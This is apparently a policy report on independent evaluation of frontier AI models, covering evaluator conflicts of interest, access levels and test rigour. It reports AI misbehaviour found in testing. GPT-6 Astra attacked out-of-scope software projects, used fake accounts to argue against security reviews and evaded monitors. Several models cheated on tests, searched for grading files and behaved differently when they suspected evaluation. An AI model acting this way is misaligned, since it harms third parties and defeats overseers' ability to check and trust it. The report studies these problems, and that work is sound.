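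Buyers were essential to tests like these. In a later round, Changi General Hospital worked with the firm Guardrails AI to test a chatbot that gives junior doctors guidance on diagnosis, treatment and doses. A developer could test its model's general medical knowledge, but only the hospital could supply its own guidelines and judge which mistakes its doctors would be likely to catch. Similarly, a Thai banking technology company had its chatbot tested on the mixture of Thai and English that people use.

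The pilot became a permanent programme in July 2025. Each test can take up to three months, ends in a published report or case study, and does not confer regulatory approval, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications. Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). These tests can help a hospital decide whether to launch a chatbot, but by then the developer has usually released the underlying model.

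Amazon's work on Fable shows that a large commercial partner can also find problems in a model's safeguards. Amazon Web Services was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, and Amazon's researchers later found the workaround that led to Fable's suspension. Most buyers have neither the expertise nor the access that this work required.

### The argument for collaboration

Joint testing looks attractive if developers and buyers have knowledge that evaluators need, if they share it more freely when the test isn't meant to judge them, and if finding and fixing flaws matters more than deciding whether the model passes. The Frontier Model Forum views outside assessment as a supplement to the developer's own expertise, which fits this argument well.

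The case for relying on the developer's knowledge is fairly strong. Anthropic's researchers are experts in testing frontier models, yet they had trouble running OpenAI's models properly through an ordinary interface. UK AISI did much better with OpenAI's help, including custom configurations that OpenAI built in response to earlier findings. An evaluator working alone may spend most of a short testing window learning how the system works.

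But a law could give an independent evaluator much of the same access by requiring developers to supply internal documents, records of known flaws and models without safeguards, while leaving the evaluator free to reach its own conclusions. It would be harder to compel an engineer to suggest a promising line of attack or build a new configuration overnight. So the need for the developer's knowledge justifies requiring the developer to cooperate, but doesn't by itself justify letting it keep the release decision.

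The developer's help can also narrow what testers look for. Anthropic valued sharing its documents because it let testers concentrate on important areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". That saves time when the developer knows which areas are important, but if it has overlooked a whole kind of attack, its advice may lead testers away from that attack.

Developers may share more when the evaluator can't block their product. Anthropic gave government testers a record of its known vulnerabilities, and a company facing a veto might ask its lawyers to review such a record before sharing it. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect, and the developers who say they prefer collaboration also benefit from keeping control of their releases.

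A developer that shares information voluntarily can also refuse to share it. If the Financial Times' account is right, UK AISI read Anthropic's internal documents in 2025 but had no access to one of the company's most capable models before release in 2026. Developers might be less candid in a compulsory test, but the test would take place every time, which matters most for the models they have most reason to hide.

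In the United States, developers might also reasonably worry that revealing a flaw in a joint test with CAISI would lead to a government order within days, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the restrictions on Fable. They might then be as guarded with CAISI as they would be with an evaluator that could veto a release, even though CAISI can't. A clear rule on when CAISI must pass its findings to other officials could reduce this fear, although no sensible rule would let it conceal an imminent danger.

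Through the find-fix-retest cycle, developers learn what is wrong with a product while they can still fix it, and the work in 2025 clearly improved products. A verdict alone doesn't make a product safer. If CAISI had given ChatGPT Agent only a failing verdict, OpenAI would still have needed to know what was wrong.

However, some problems cannot be fixed quickly. Mythos Preview's ability to attack software also made it useful for defence, and in May 2026 Anthropic believed that no company had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. More testing could describe the danger in more detail, but someone still had to decide whether to release the model. Anthropic chose to wait, but a competitor with the same test results could have chosen differently.

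A list of repaired flaws also doesn't show how many remain. Testers can estimate that number by comparing what two separate teams find. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. If the teams searched independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four are still undiscovered.

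Now suppose the developer gives both teams the same advice about where to look, and 9 flaws appear on both lists. The estimated total falls to about 13, which is how many the teams have found between them. Almost nothing would seem to be left, even if there were many more flaws in places the developer never mentioned. These numbers are invented, and real flaws vary a lot in how hard they are to find, but the example shows why help that makes testers faster can also make their results misleadingly reassuring. A joint programme could avoid some of this by withholding the developer's advice from one team until it had finished its own search.

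Buyers' interests are a separate problem. Many want a powerful model as early as possible, and a buyer that raises too many objections may fear losing its place in the next early-access programme. Refusing to buy also puts a buyer at a disadvantage when only a few companies sell models of similar quality and its competitors already use one.

Early access can push buyers towards caution instead. A bank with Mythos Preview had time to fix its software before criminals got a comparable model, so it gained from any delay in the general release. It might therefore exaggerate the danger of that release. Neither incentive makes the buyer a good judge of what is best for everyone else.

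Buyers' power to refuse a model works best when they would suffer from its mistakes. A hospital has strong reasons to reject a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose, because the error could harm its patients and the hospital might have to pay compensation. If the same model helped someone on another continent make a biological weapon, the hospital would suffer almost none of the harm.

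## Conflicts of interest: who pays, who chooses and who hires

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose from a judgement it is supposed to make impartially, even if it never buys or sells a model. An evaluator with a conflict can still be completely honest. But readers usually can't tell whether a conflict affected a report, so it helps to know who paid the evaluator, who chose it and who might hire it next.

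### How a conflict can affect a truthful report

An evaluator can favor a developer without writing anything false. In UK AISI's supply-chain simulation, clearer instructions nearly eliminated GPT-6 Astra's attacks. An evaluator that wanted to please OpenAI could have run only the version with clearer instructions and reported the result accurately. An evaluator can also choose the more favorable wording, since "we found no evidence of sabotage" and "we had too little time to look for sabotage" could describe the same three days of work. If the evidence is ambiguous, it can give the developer the benefit of the doubt.

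A fee that depends on the result gives the evaluator an obvious temptation, and a flat fee can also affect the work. An evaluator that earns the same amount however hard it tries can save money by doing less elicitation. The developer then gets a reassuringly low score that understates what the model can do, even though every number in the report is correct.

The hope of repeat work may influence an evaluator more than the current fee. Developers release new models every few months and can choose a different evaluator each time. The evaluator can guess what would get it hired again, so the developer doesn't have to ask for a more favorable report.

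Evaluators that take no money have a similar problem, because they need access to the next model. METR, a nonprofit, acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it relies on strong working relationships with companies. It wrote that this affected the design of the exercise, in which it offered companies a "silent exit option", and made METR slower to contest the redactions they wanted. Other evaluators that depend on invitations are probably under the same pressure.

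An evaluator who owns shares in a developer gains if a launch goes well, and may lean towards approval in a borderline case. Shares in a competitor create the opposite incentive.

People also move between evaluators and developers. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has written that the nonprofit has to compete with frontier companies for staff. People who could work at either make good evaluators because they know how developers build models and safeguards. But someone who hopes to join a developer may avoid offending it, and someone who has just left may share its assumptions about which risks are worth testing, or may bear a grudge.

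An evaluator may also judge its own work, which accountants call a self-review threat. CAISI and UK AISI spent months helping OpenAI and Anthropic strengthen their safeguards, so if they later assess the same safeguards, they are partly assessing their own advice. They might test a safeguard against the attacks they had in mind when they gave the advice, and overlook others. METR has a milder version of this conflict. It prototyped the approach of strengthening safeguards as models' measured capabilities increase. Many developers adopted policies based on that approach, and METR now reviews some of their risk assessments.

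### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these conflicts matter comes from other industries. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must have a yearly environmental audit. The plant picks and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happened when plants could no longer choose their auditors.

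Their experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system and left the rest in the ordinary one. In the reformed system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a common pool. The rate was 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to do the work properly. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000, often too little to cover all the required measurements.

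The researchers also had independent engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these rechecks but not when or where they would happen. In the second year, the rechecks affected auditors' pay. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

In the ordinary system, rechecks showed that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than very low ones. Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Auditors in the ordinary system also understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the reform closed 50% to 70% of that gap.

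Some firms audited plants in both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully in the reformed one. This suggests that the reform changed how auditors behaved, rather than only attracting more honest ones. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

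Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the common pool, the rechecks or the bonuses. They argue that the parts support each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with rechecks. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe its randomly assigned auditor. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

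The ordinary system's safeguards had not been enough to make audit reports honest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Everyone also knew who was paying the auditors. Yet before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

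### Garages and bond ratings

New York State has private garages test cars' emissions at a price the state sets. Since garages can't compete on the price of the test, they can compete by being lenient to attract customers, who may return for years of repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether nearby competitors made garages more lenient, using about 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities.

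Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.07 percentage points in the chance that a car would pass. Only 7% of cars failed, so that rise amounts to passing about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect was slightly larger after the researchers adjusted for each car's age, mileage, model and neighbourhood.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because busy neighbourhoods might differ from quiet ones in other ways. But two comparisons make competition a convincing explanation. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities, didn't become more lenient when they had more neighbours. And the effect almost disappeared for cars from model year 2001 onwards, which were subject to a stricter testing rule that made results harder to manipulate.

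New garages responded to competition much more strongly than established ones. They had few loyal customers, and three-quarters of them closed within two years, so turning a customer away was riskier for them.

Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluations because they involve expert judgement and the market has only a few major agencies. A rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Until 1970, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for bond ratings. Moody's then started charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

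While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered an issuer's borrowing cost by about 0.1 percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since companies that pay for a rating might also give the agency better information about themselves, and S&P's old ratings might have been too harsh. But better information wouldn't easily explain why only those bonds' ratings rose.

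### What carries over to frontier AI

The bias was slight for bonds and garages, but so large in Gujarat that the audits were nearly useless to the regulator. Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI evaluators, so their bias can't be quantified. The studies are more useful for showing which conditions make a conflict harmful.

Losing a single client would matter more to a firm that tests AI models for a few developers than to a Gujarat audit team. An audit team could take on 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one would lose a fifteenth of its work. A firm that divided its time equally between four AI developers would lose a quarter. A developer also has more at stake than almost any bond issuer or factory, and S&P's ratings became more generous where more was at stake.

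Evaluators are scarce, so a developer that drops a respected one may struggle to find another with the same skills. This gives evaluators some protection, but only if the developer needs an evaluation. In Gujarat, a plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity. About 30% of the plants in the study still filed nothing in a given year, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. A frontier developer in the United States, by contrast, can decline an outside test without legal penalty. Even if someone else paid the evaluators, they would still depend on the developer for access.

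Adding evaluators could make the problem worse if developers still choose among them. Bennett and colleagues found that the first nearby competitor had about three times as much effect on a garage as the average one. They also cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that credit ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Frontier AI needs more evaluators because the existing ones can't test everything. But a new firm without an established reputation will be keen to win its first large client, as New York's new garages were.

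The results for newer cars are more encouraging, because they suggest that conflicts do less harm when a test leaves less room for discretion. An evaluator can tell fairly clearly whether a model broke into UK AISI's simulated Zero Energy network, but has to use judgement to decide whether its behaviour in a hundred conversations amounts to deception, so who paid the evaluator matters more in the second case.

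Rechecking is easier for AI than for pollution in one respect, because a second evaluator could test exactly the same checkpoint as the first, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the engineers in Gujarat used the same standard methods as the auditors, whereas two AI evaluators might use different elicitation methods. If their scores then differ, it may be hard to tell whether the evaluator with the lower score was lenient, less skilled or short of time.

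### Who funds the evaluators

METR and Apollo Research have opposite policies on payment. METR relies on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also won't take donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced its first very large grant, from a collaborative funding programme. METR's other donors include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

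According to METR's *Featured Research*, the nonprofit accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier systems, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free usage. METR describes the free usage as "significant" and uses it for engineering and research as well as evaluations. If a company stopped providing it, METR's engineering and research would also become more expensive.

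In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. That should make it easier to pay for computing power and to compete with developers for staff. It also means that METR can lose a company's goodwill without endangering its finances. But METR can't buy access to an unreleased model, as its own account of its dealings with companies makes clear.

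Donors can create conflicts too. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and its donors presumably care about those risks, so an alarming finding might attract more donations than a dull one. Donors are more likely to affect which tests METR runs, since it mostly studies whether developers could lose control of their systems and spends much less time on everyday failures, such as bad medical advice. That is a reasonable specialism, but it means that a favourable METR report provides little information about other problems.

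Apollo Research generally asks those it works for to pay a fair market rate, because it wants AI evaluation to resemble larger, established industries (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It doesn't accept fees that depend on the result, and it doesn't take grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of evaluations of that developer.

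These rules deal well with equity and with fees tied to results, but they don't remove the incentive to win repeat work. Apollo's advice against deploying the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 shows that a paid evaluator can still be blunt. Anthropic didn't have Apollo test the final version. It may just have been short of time, but a less principled evaluator could look at this sequence and decide to soften its criticism.

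METR's approach looks better for independence, but it would be hard to extend to every frontier release because donors would have to cover all the costs indefinitely. The Gujarat experiment also suggests that paying evaluators properly is part of the solution, since auditors there became more honest while earning more, and the plants couldn't choose or dismiss them. A developer's power to drop its evaluator is probably a more serious problem than the fee.

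Commercial firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan have the same conflict as Apollo, and their owners also expect a profit. Outsiders can't judge how serious the conflict is without knowing how much of a firm's revenue comes from each developer. Accenture is so large that a single evaluation hardly affects its income, but a consultancy may also want to sell its clients services built on the developer's models. In that case, good relations with the developer could be worth far more than the evaluation fee.

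Irregular's part in the misunderstanding that left Claude models connected to the internet during tests is a further complication. If Irregular or Anthropic had to judge how far the models were at fault for the intrusions that followed, it would also be judging its own part in the set-up.

### Rules for private evaluators

Brundage and colleagues propose several rules to support their ban on auditors having a financial stake in the companies they audit. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies couldn't shop around for an auditor with easier terms. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

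Disclosure takes little effort and is worth requiring, because readers can't allow for a conflict they don't know about. But in Gujarat, everyone involved knew about the conflict, and auditors still falsified their reports. Disclosure helps only if someone can act on it, for instance by refusing to rely on a report from an evaluator that gets half its income from the developer.

A ban on equity is easy to justify, because an evaluator doesn't need shares in a developer to do its job. A limit on the share of revenue from any one developer is harder to apply in such a small market. If four developers bought equal amounts of work from an evaluator, each would provide 25% of its revenue, so the evaluator couldn't meet a 10% limit without other customers. A long cooling-off period would keep some of the best people out of the job, because few people know how to test a frontier model and many of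 them have worked for a developer.

The AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to control their own analysis, which protects them from a developer that tries to rewrite their conclusions. The requirement is less useful when evaluators want to be invited back, because they can still choose gentle wording.

The proposal closest to the rechecks in Gujarat is for an "auditor of auditors". Brundage and colleagues propose that policymakers create a nonprofit body that could hold auditors to account, including by revoking their accreditation. They model it on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Gujarat's regulator could also strike off auditors, but it treated its review of their reports as a formality. The new body would therefore need to repeat some of the tests itself, or pay someone to do so, and developers would have to give it access to the same checkpoints.

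The people proposing these rules also have interests. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and several other assessment organisations, which could gain work and influence if governments required audits. These staff also know more than most people about how developers pressure evaluators. Their affiliations appear on the first page, so readers can take them into account.

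### Government evaluators

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, but the government it belongs to may have several other dealings with the developer. The US government's relationship with Anthropic is an extreme example. The Pentagon was a customer that wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, promotes American industry but also forced Claude Fable 5 offline. The government is also fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain designation, which a federal judge called "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

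These roles could bias an evaluation in different directions. A government that wants to buy a model has a reason to play down its dangers, or to count a refusal to help with weapons as a defect. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign competitors may be reluctant to publish bad results about them. Officials in a legal dispute with a developer might welcome an embarrassing finding. Senior officials could bias the results without anyone at CAISI falsifying a test, by asking it to examine one company's models more closely than another's.

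The appointment of CAISI's director in spring 2026 shows how hard it is to separate an ordinary conflict of interest from politics. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, given the administration's dispute with the company. Burns had moved across the country for the job and given up his Anthropic equity.

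The concern about Burns was legitimate, because giving up his shares removed a financial interest but not his friendships or his views about his former employer. The cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues recommend might well have kept him out of the job too. CAISI could instead have let him stay and had someone else handle Anthropic's models, as Apollo does with conflicted staff. However, a director who can't deal with one of the most important developers is of limited use.

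But a neutral rule would have covered his time at OpenAI too, and the reported concern was about Anthropic. It would also have applied before his appointment, not four days into it. Given the reported reason, officials seem to have been worried at least partly about his loyalty in the dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, could reasonably conclude that seeming friendly to Anthropic would be risky.

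CAISI is also poorly placed to resist political pressure. Congress had not given it permanent legal standing by May 2026, so the administration could easily change its leadership and priorities. Its director may lose the job for upsetting the White House, much as a private evaluator may lose a developer's business.

There is some evidence that CAISI hasn't simply taken the government's side. Anthropic reported that CAISI agreed the company's safeguards for Fable were extremely strong, while other parts of the government were still in conflict with the company. This evidence is weaker than it seems because Anthropic is the source. CAISI's judgement may have been correct, but it also suited both sides, since the government was by then negotiating to let Fable return.

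Other governments have similar conflicts. California is suing OpenAI, and one of its agencies can designate independent verifiers. The attorney general and that agency are separate, but a verifier seeking the state's approval might wonder whether a favourable report on OpenAI would help its application. UK AISI has no comparable dispute with Anthropic, but it depends on the company's cooperation. UK AISI also funds METR, so agreement between the two is slightly less reassuring than it would be without that financial connection.

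## Rigour: what access and independence each contribute

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still run a bad test. A rigorous test measures the right thing, finds the limits of what the model can do, and produces a result that others can check. Evaluators need independence for some of this and the developer's cooperation for the rest.

### What makes a test rigorous

Models can score well on a test without having the ability it is supposed to measure. UK AISI's cyber tests ask a model to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. In July 2026 the institute reported that all five models it studied tried to cheat, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If scoring only checked for the string, successful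 cheating would count as hacking skill. UK AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes capability results. It knows of no cheating that these reviewers missed, but it can't be certain there was none.

Independence helps most with choosing what to measure, since a developer may not think of the test that would embarrass it, or may not want to run it. The developer can then help by spotting mistakes in the set-up, which independent evaluators also make. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy, UK AISI's simulated company network, let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was still hard to crack, as GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but the two Astra models' successes don't show that they could have got through the outer layer.

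Cooperation matters more for pushing a model to its limit, because the developer knows which tools and prompts suit its model and can pay for long runs. UK AISI described its Zero Energy results as a minimum, Engadget reported, and thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved them. It has also found that raising the cap on computing power changes how capable models look and how fast the frontier seems to move, according to a summary on its blog.

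How an evaluator counts successes also matters. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten long cyberattack scenarios, and at least once in nine of them. An attacker who can keep trying cares about whether the model ever succeeds. An independent evaluator has good reason to measure this, while a developer that would have to delay its launch after a high score has a reason to stop testing early.

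Checking a result takes both cooperation and independence. A second evaluator needs the same checkpoint in the same configuration, which only the developer can supply before release. The first evaluator also has to be free to publish its mistakes. UK AISI disclosed the router fault. It also disclosed that it had switched off a Windows protection for stored passwords and that nobody was defending the network during the attack. Readers can use these details to decide how far to discount the result.

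### What each level of access adds

An evaluator who has only the developer's documents can do little more than repeat the developer's claims. With access to the public interface, an evaluator can show that the product gave a particular dangerous answer to a particular request. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this "black-box" access, in which the auditor sees only the system's outputs, as the minimum for an informative audit. The results come from the system itself, and an auditor can use the same methods regardless of how the model works internally.

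**A version without safeguards** lets an evaluator claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because refusals no longer hide what the model can do. Evaluators can also use this version to find out what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards.

**Visible reasoning** supports claims about what a model took into account when it acted. In UK AISI's supply-chain simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking anything. An automated reply left the decision to the model, which sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person. An evaluator who saw only the messages and actions might have called this an honest misunderstanding.

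Apollo Research reported that Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than GPT-5.5 did. Apollo couldn't compare Astra with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same way because it had never had access to Sol's reasoning.

However, written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. OpenAI tested how well its models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), GPT-5.5 succeeded only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, but Astra's success rate was 60.9%. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra described a sunlit desk with a ceramic mug, then answered the question correctly. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needs for harder tasks inside unrelated text.

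**Model internals** can provide evidence that a model recognised a test without saying so in writing. This evidence comes from activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its output. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) recounts that Anthropic examined activations in Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning. When Anthropic suppressed the activity linked to evaluation awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. An evaluator could use this method to show that a model's good behaviour depended partly on its suspicion that it was being tested. But researchers have to infer what activations mean, so a detector built to find awareness of tests may respond to something else that tests have in common.

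**Training records** help explain why a model did well. OpenAI built one of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training, and says it created no training exercises aimed at a second test. If this is true, good scores mean more, because the model hadn't practised for the tests. Outsiders can't confirm it without seeing what the company trained the model on.

Apollo Research proposes that third parties review sensitive material from training runs and publish only their conclusions. It acknowledges that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. But detecting scheming takes expertise that isn't central to building products, and a specialist could spread the cost of developing that expertise across several companies. Spreading the cost would work only if such reviews became normal, since a specialist that did a single review would have no other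 clients to share it.

Access to **internal systems** lets an outsider check whether a developer's precautions work inside the company. OpenAI says that it monitors all internal work in which Astra uses tools. In simulated sabotage tests, OpenAI staff told Astra to evade the monitors, and it sometimes avoided triggering the kind of alert that pages the security team. To judge the real system, an outsider would have to see actual alerts and how staff responded to them. Embedded assessments are meant to make this possible.

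### What access evaluators have had

In 2024 researchers were already debating how much access evaluators needed. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued for access beyond the interface. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* put more weight on the advantages of black-box audits and the risks of stronger access, and asked when stronger access was necessary. The two positions are compatible, because access that is enough for one purpose may not be enough for another. Access through an interface is enough to show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but not that a model which behaves well in tests would behave well elsewhere. The second kind of claim has become more important since 2024, as models have got better at recognising tests.

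For an edition of its AI Safety Index that covered models from 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked developers about outside testing. Four companies described the access they had given.

| Developer and model | Deepest access for any outside evaluator | Longest continuous access before release | Did outside tests finish before wide internal use? | Who could publish the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
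| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, with no filters | Two to three weeks | No | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Interface with safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Not stated | Google's own experts wrote internal reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model, with no filters | More than five weeks | Yes | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
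| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, with no filters | Not stated | Yes, for tests of cyberattacks and scheming | Evaluators, after release, without company approval |

None of the four reported giving outsiders access to model internals. According to Anthropic's published documents, outside testers had interface access, and UK AISI and Apollo tested early snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The index contained no information on outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

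The developers supplied most of these answers themselves, and some are hard to check. xAI reported deep access over a long period but didn't name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them how they used it. Google DeepMind didn't name its evaluators either. OpenAI named nine organisations, but it had the final say over what its system card included about their work. Its evaluators could publish without approval only if they ran their tests separately on the released model, too late to affect the launch.

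Some evaluators got more access in 2026. In the testing of Astra, SecureBio had a helpful-only checkpoint, and Apollo and UK AISI could both read the model's reasoning, though Apollo could for only two of its three days of testing. Most published work on model internals still comes from developers' own staff, as in Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview.

### What a test of the final checkpoint can miss

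A developer's staff may use a model for weeks before outsiders test it. Outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it widely inside the company. Their results could still inform the public release but came too late to prevent anything the model might have done to OpenAI's own systems.

On 7 August 2026, almost four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. It based this conclusion partly on internal tests from the previous few days. OpenAI then had to pause some internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, so people were already using the model when the company discovered how dangerous it might be.

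Products also change after a release. On 29 September OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. A model that works continuously for weeks has more opportunities to cause harm than one that answers a question and stops. In October 2024 UK AISI recommended testing when a model in training overtakes the previous best, when the developer adds tools or lets customers fine-tune it, and when outside research makes it possible to get more out of existing models. A release rule that applied only to the final checkpoint would not require testing on any of these occasions.

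Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with because better timing doesn't solve it. In November 2025 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo reported that verbalised awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. His *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) also described models that searched for the files used to grade them. By September 2026 Apollo had found awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting. The 2025 and 2026 figures may not be comparable, because the rate depends heavily on the tests.

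Apollo and OpenAI have shown that this awareness can change behaviour. They edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model during tests of covert rule-breaking. When they removed passages about whether it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators who could only read the reasoning might have noticed a correlation, but they couldn't have run this experiment.

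OpenAI has some evidence that awareness doesn't explain all of Astra's good behaviour. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was slightly larger, about 57%, after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model expressed a suspicion. But this filter would have missed suspicions the models never wrote down, and Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview suggests there can be many more of those.

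More realistic tests would help, but it is hard to build a test environment that gives the model no clues. An AI agent in one of UK AISI's own isolated test environments worked out which organisation was running it and who its human operator was. OpenAI's replayed tasks were more convincing. When asked to pick the real record from a pair, a model chose the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Even so, Astra voiced suspicion in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original records, which came from several models.

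### UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

The finding from the supply-chain simulation required both the developer's cooperation and an outsider's choice of test. UK AISI based the scenario on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. One was an attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5 during UK AISI's own testing that summer, which the institute had disclosed. UK AISI then placed OpenAI's model in a similar but fully simulated situation.

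UK AISI tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, though nobody had asked it to attack them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, Astra used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly identified a problem. OpenAI's system card had earlier reported malicious actions in 12% of runs, but UK AISI hadn't finished its experiments by then, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the 29.2%.

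OpenAI had run its own test for a similar fault, and the models ranked in the opposite order. It took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this "honeypot" in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. A reader would think from this test alone that the new model had stopped breaking out of difficult exercises, and from UK AISI's alone that the problem had become almost five times as common.

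OpenAI warned that its result covered only two planted services and didn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary. The disagreement has several possible explanations. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training, which may have taught Astra to leave test infrastructure alone without teaching it to do the same with strangers' software. Astra may also have attacked in UK AISI's simulation because it realised that the internet there was fake. UK AISI considers this awareness the main limitation of its results.

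OpenAI's cooperation made the test possible. An outsider testing Astra after its release would have been up against the classifiers, which are designed to block this kind of attack, and would have learned much less about what the model does when the classifiers fail. UK AISI's independence mattered for the choice of scenario. OpenAI had designed its honeypot after the Hugging Face break-in, its own worst incident. UK AISI tests several companies' models, so it had seen a different failure itself and could check whether OpenAI's model shared it. OpenAI's staff could have thought of the same test, but the one they published was reassuring.

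The result still doesn't show how often Astra would attack real software projects, especially with its standard safeguards on. The method also depends on something having gone wrong before. UK AISI said that finding failures no earlier model has shown is "an urgent and open technical question".

### Could the law compel access?

UK AISI could run this test only because OpenAI agreed to provide the model. The access that makes a test informative usually comes from the company being tested, which can give less access next time or choose another evaluator. Evaluators can protect their independence by refusing to rely on the developer, but they then have to draw conclusions from weaker evidence.

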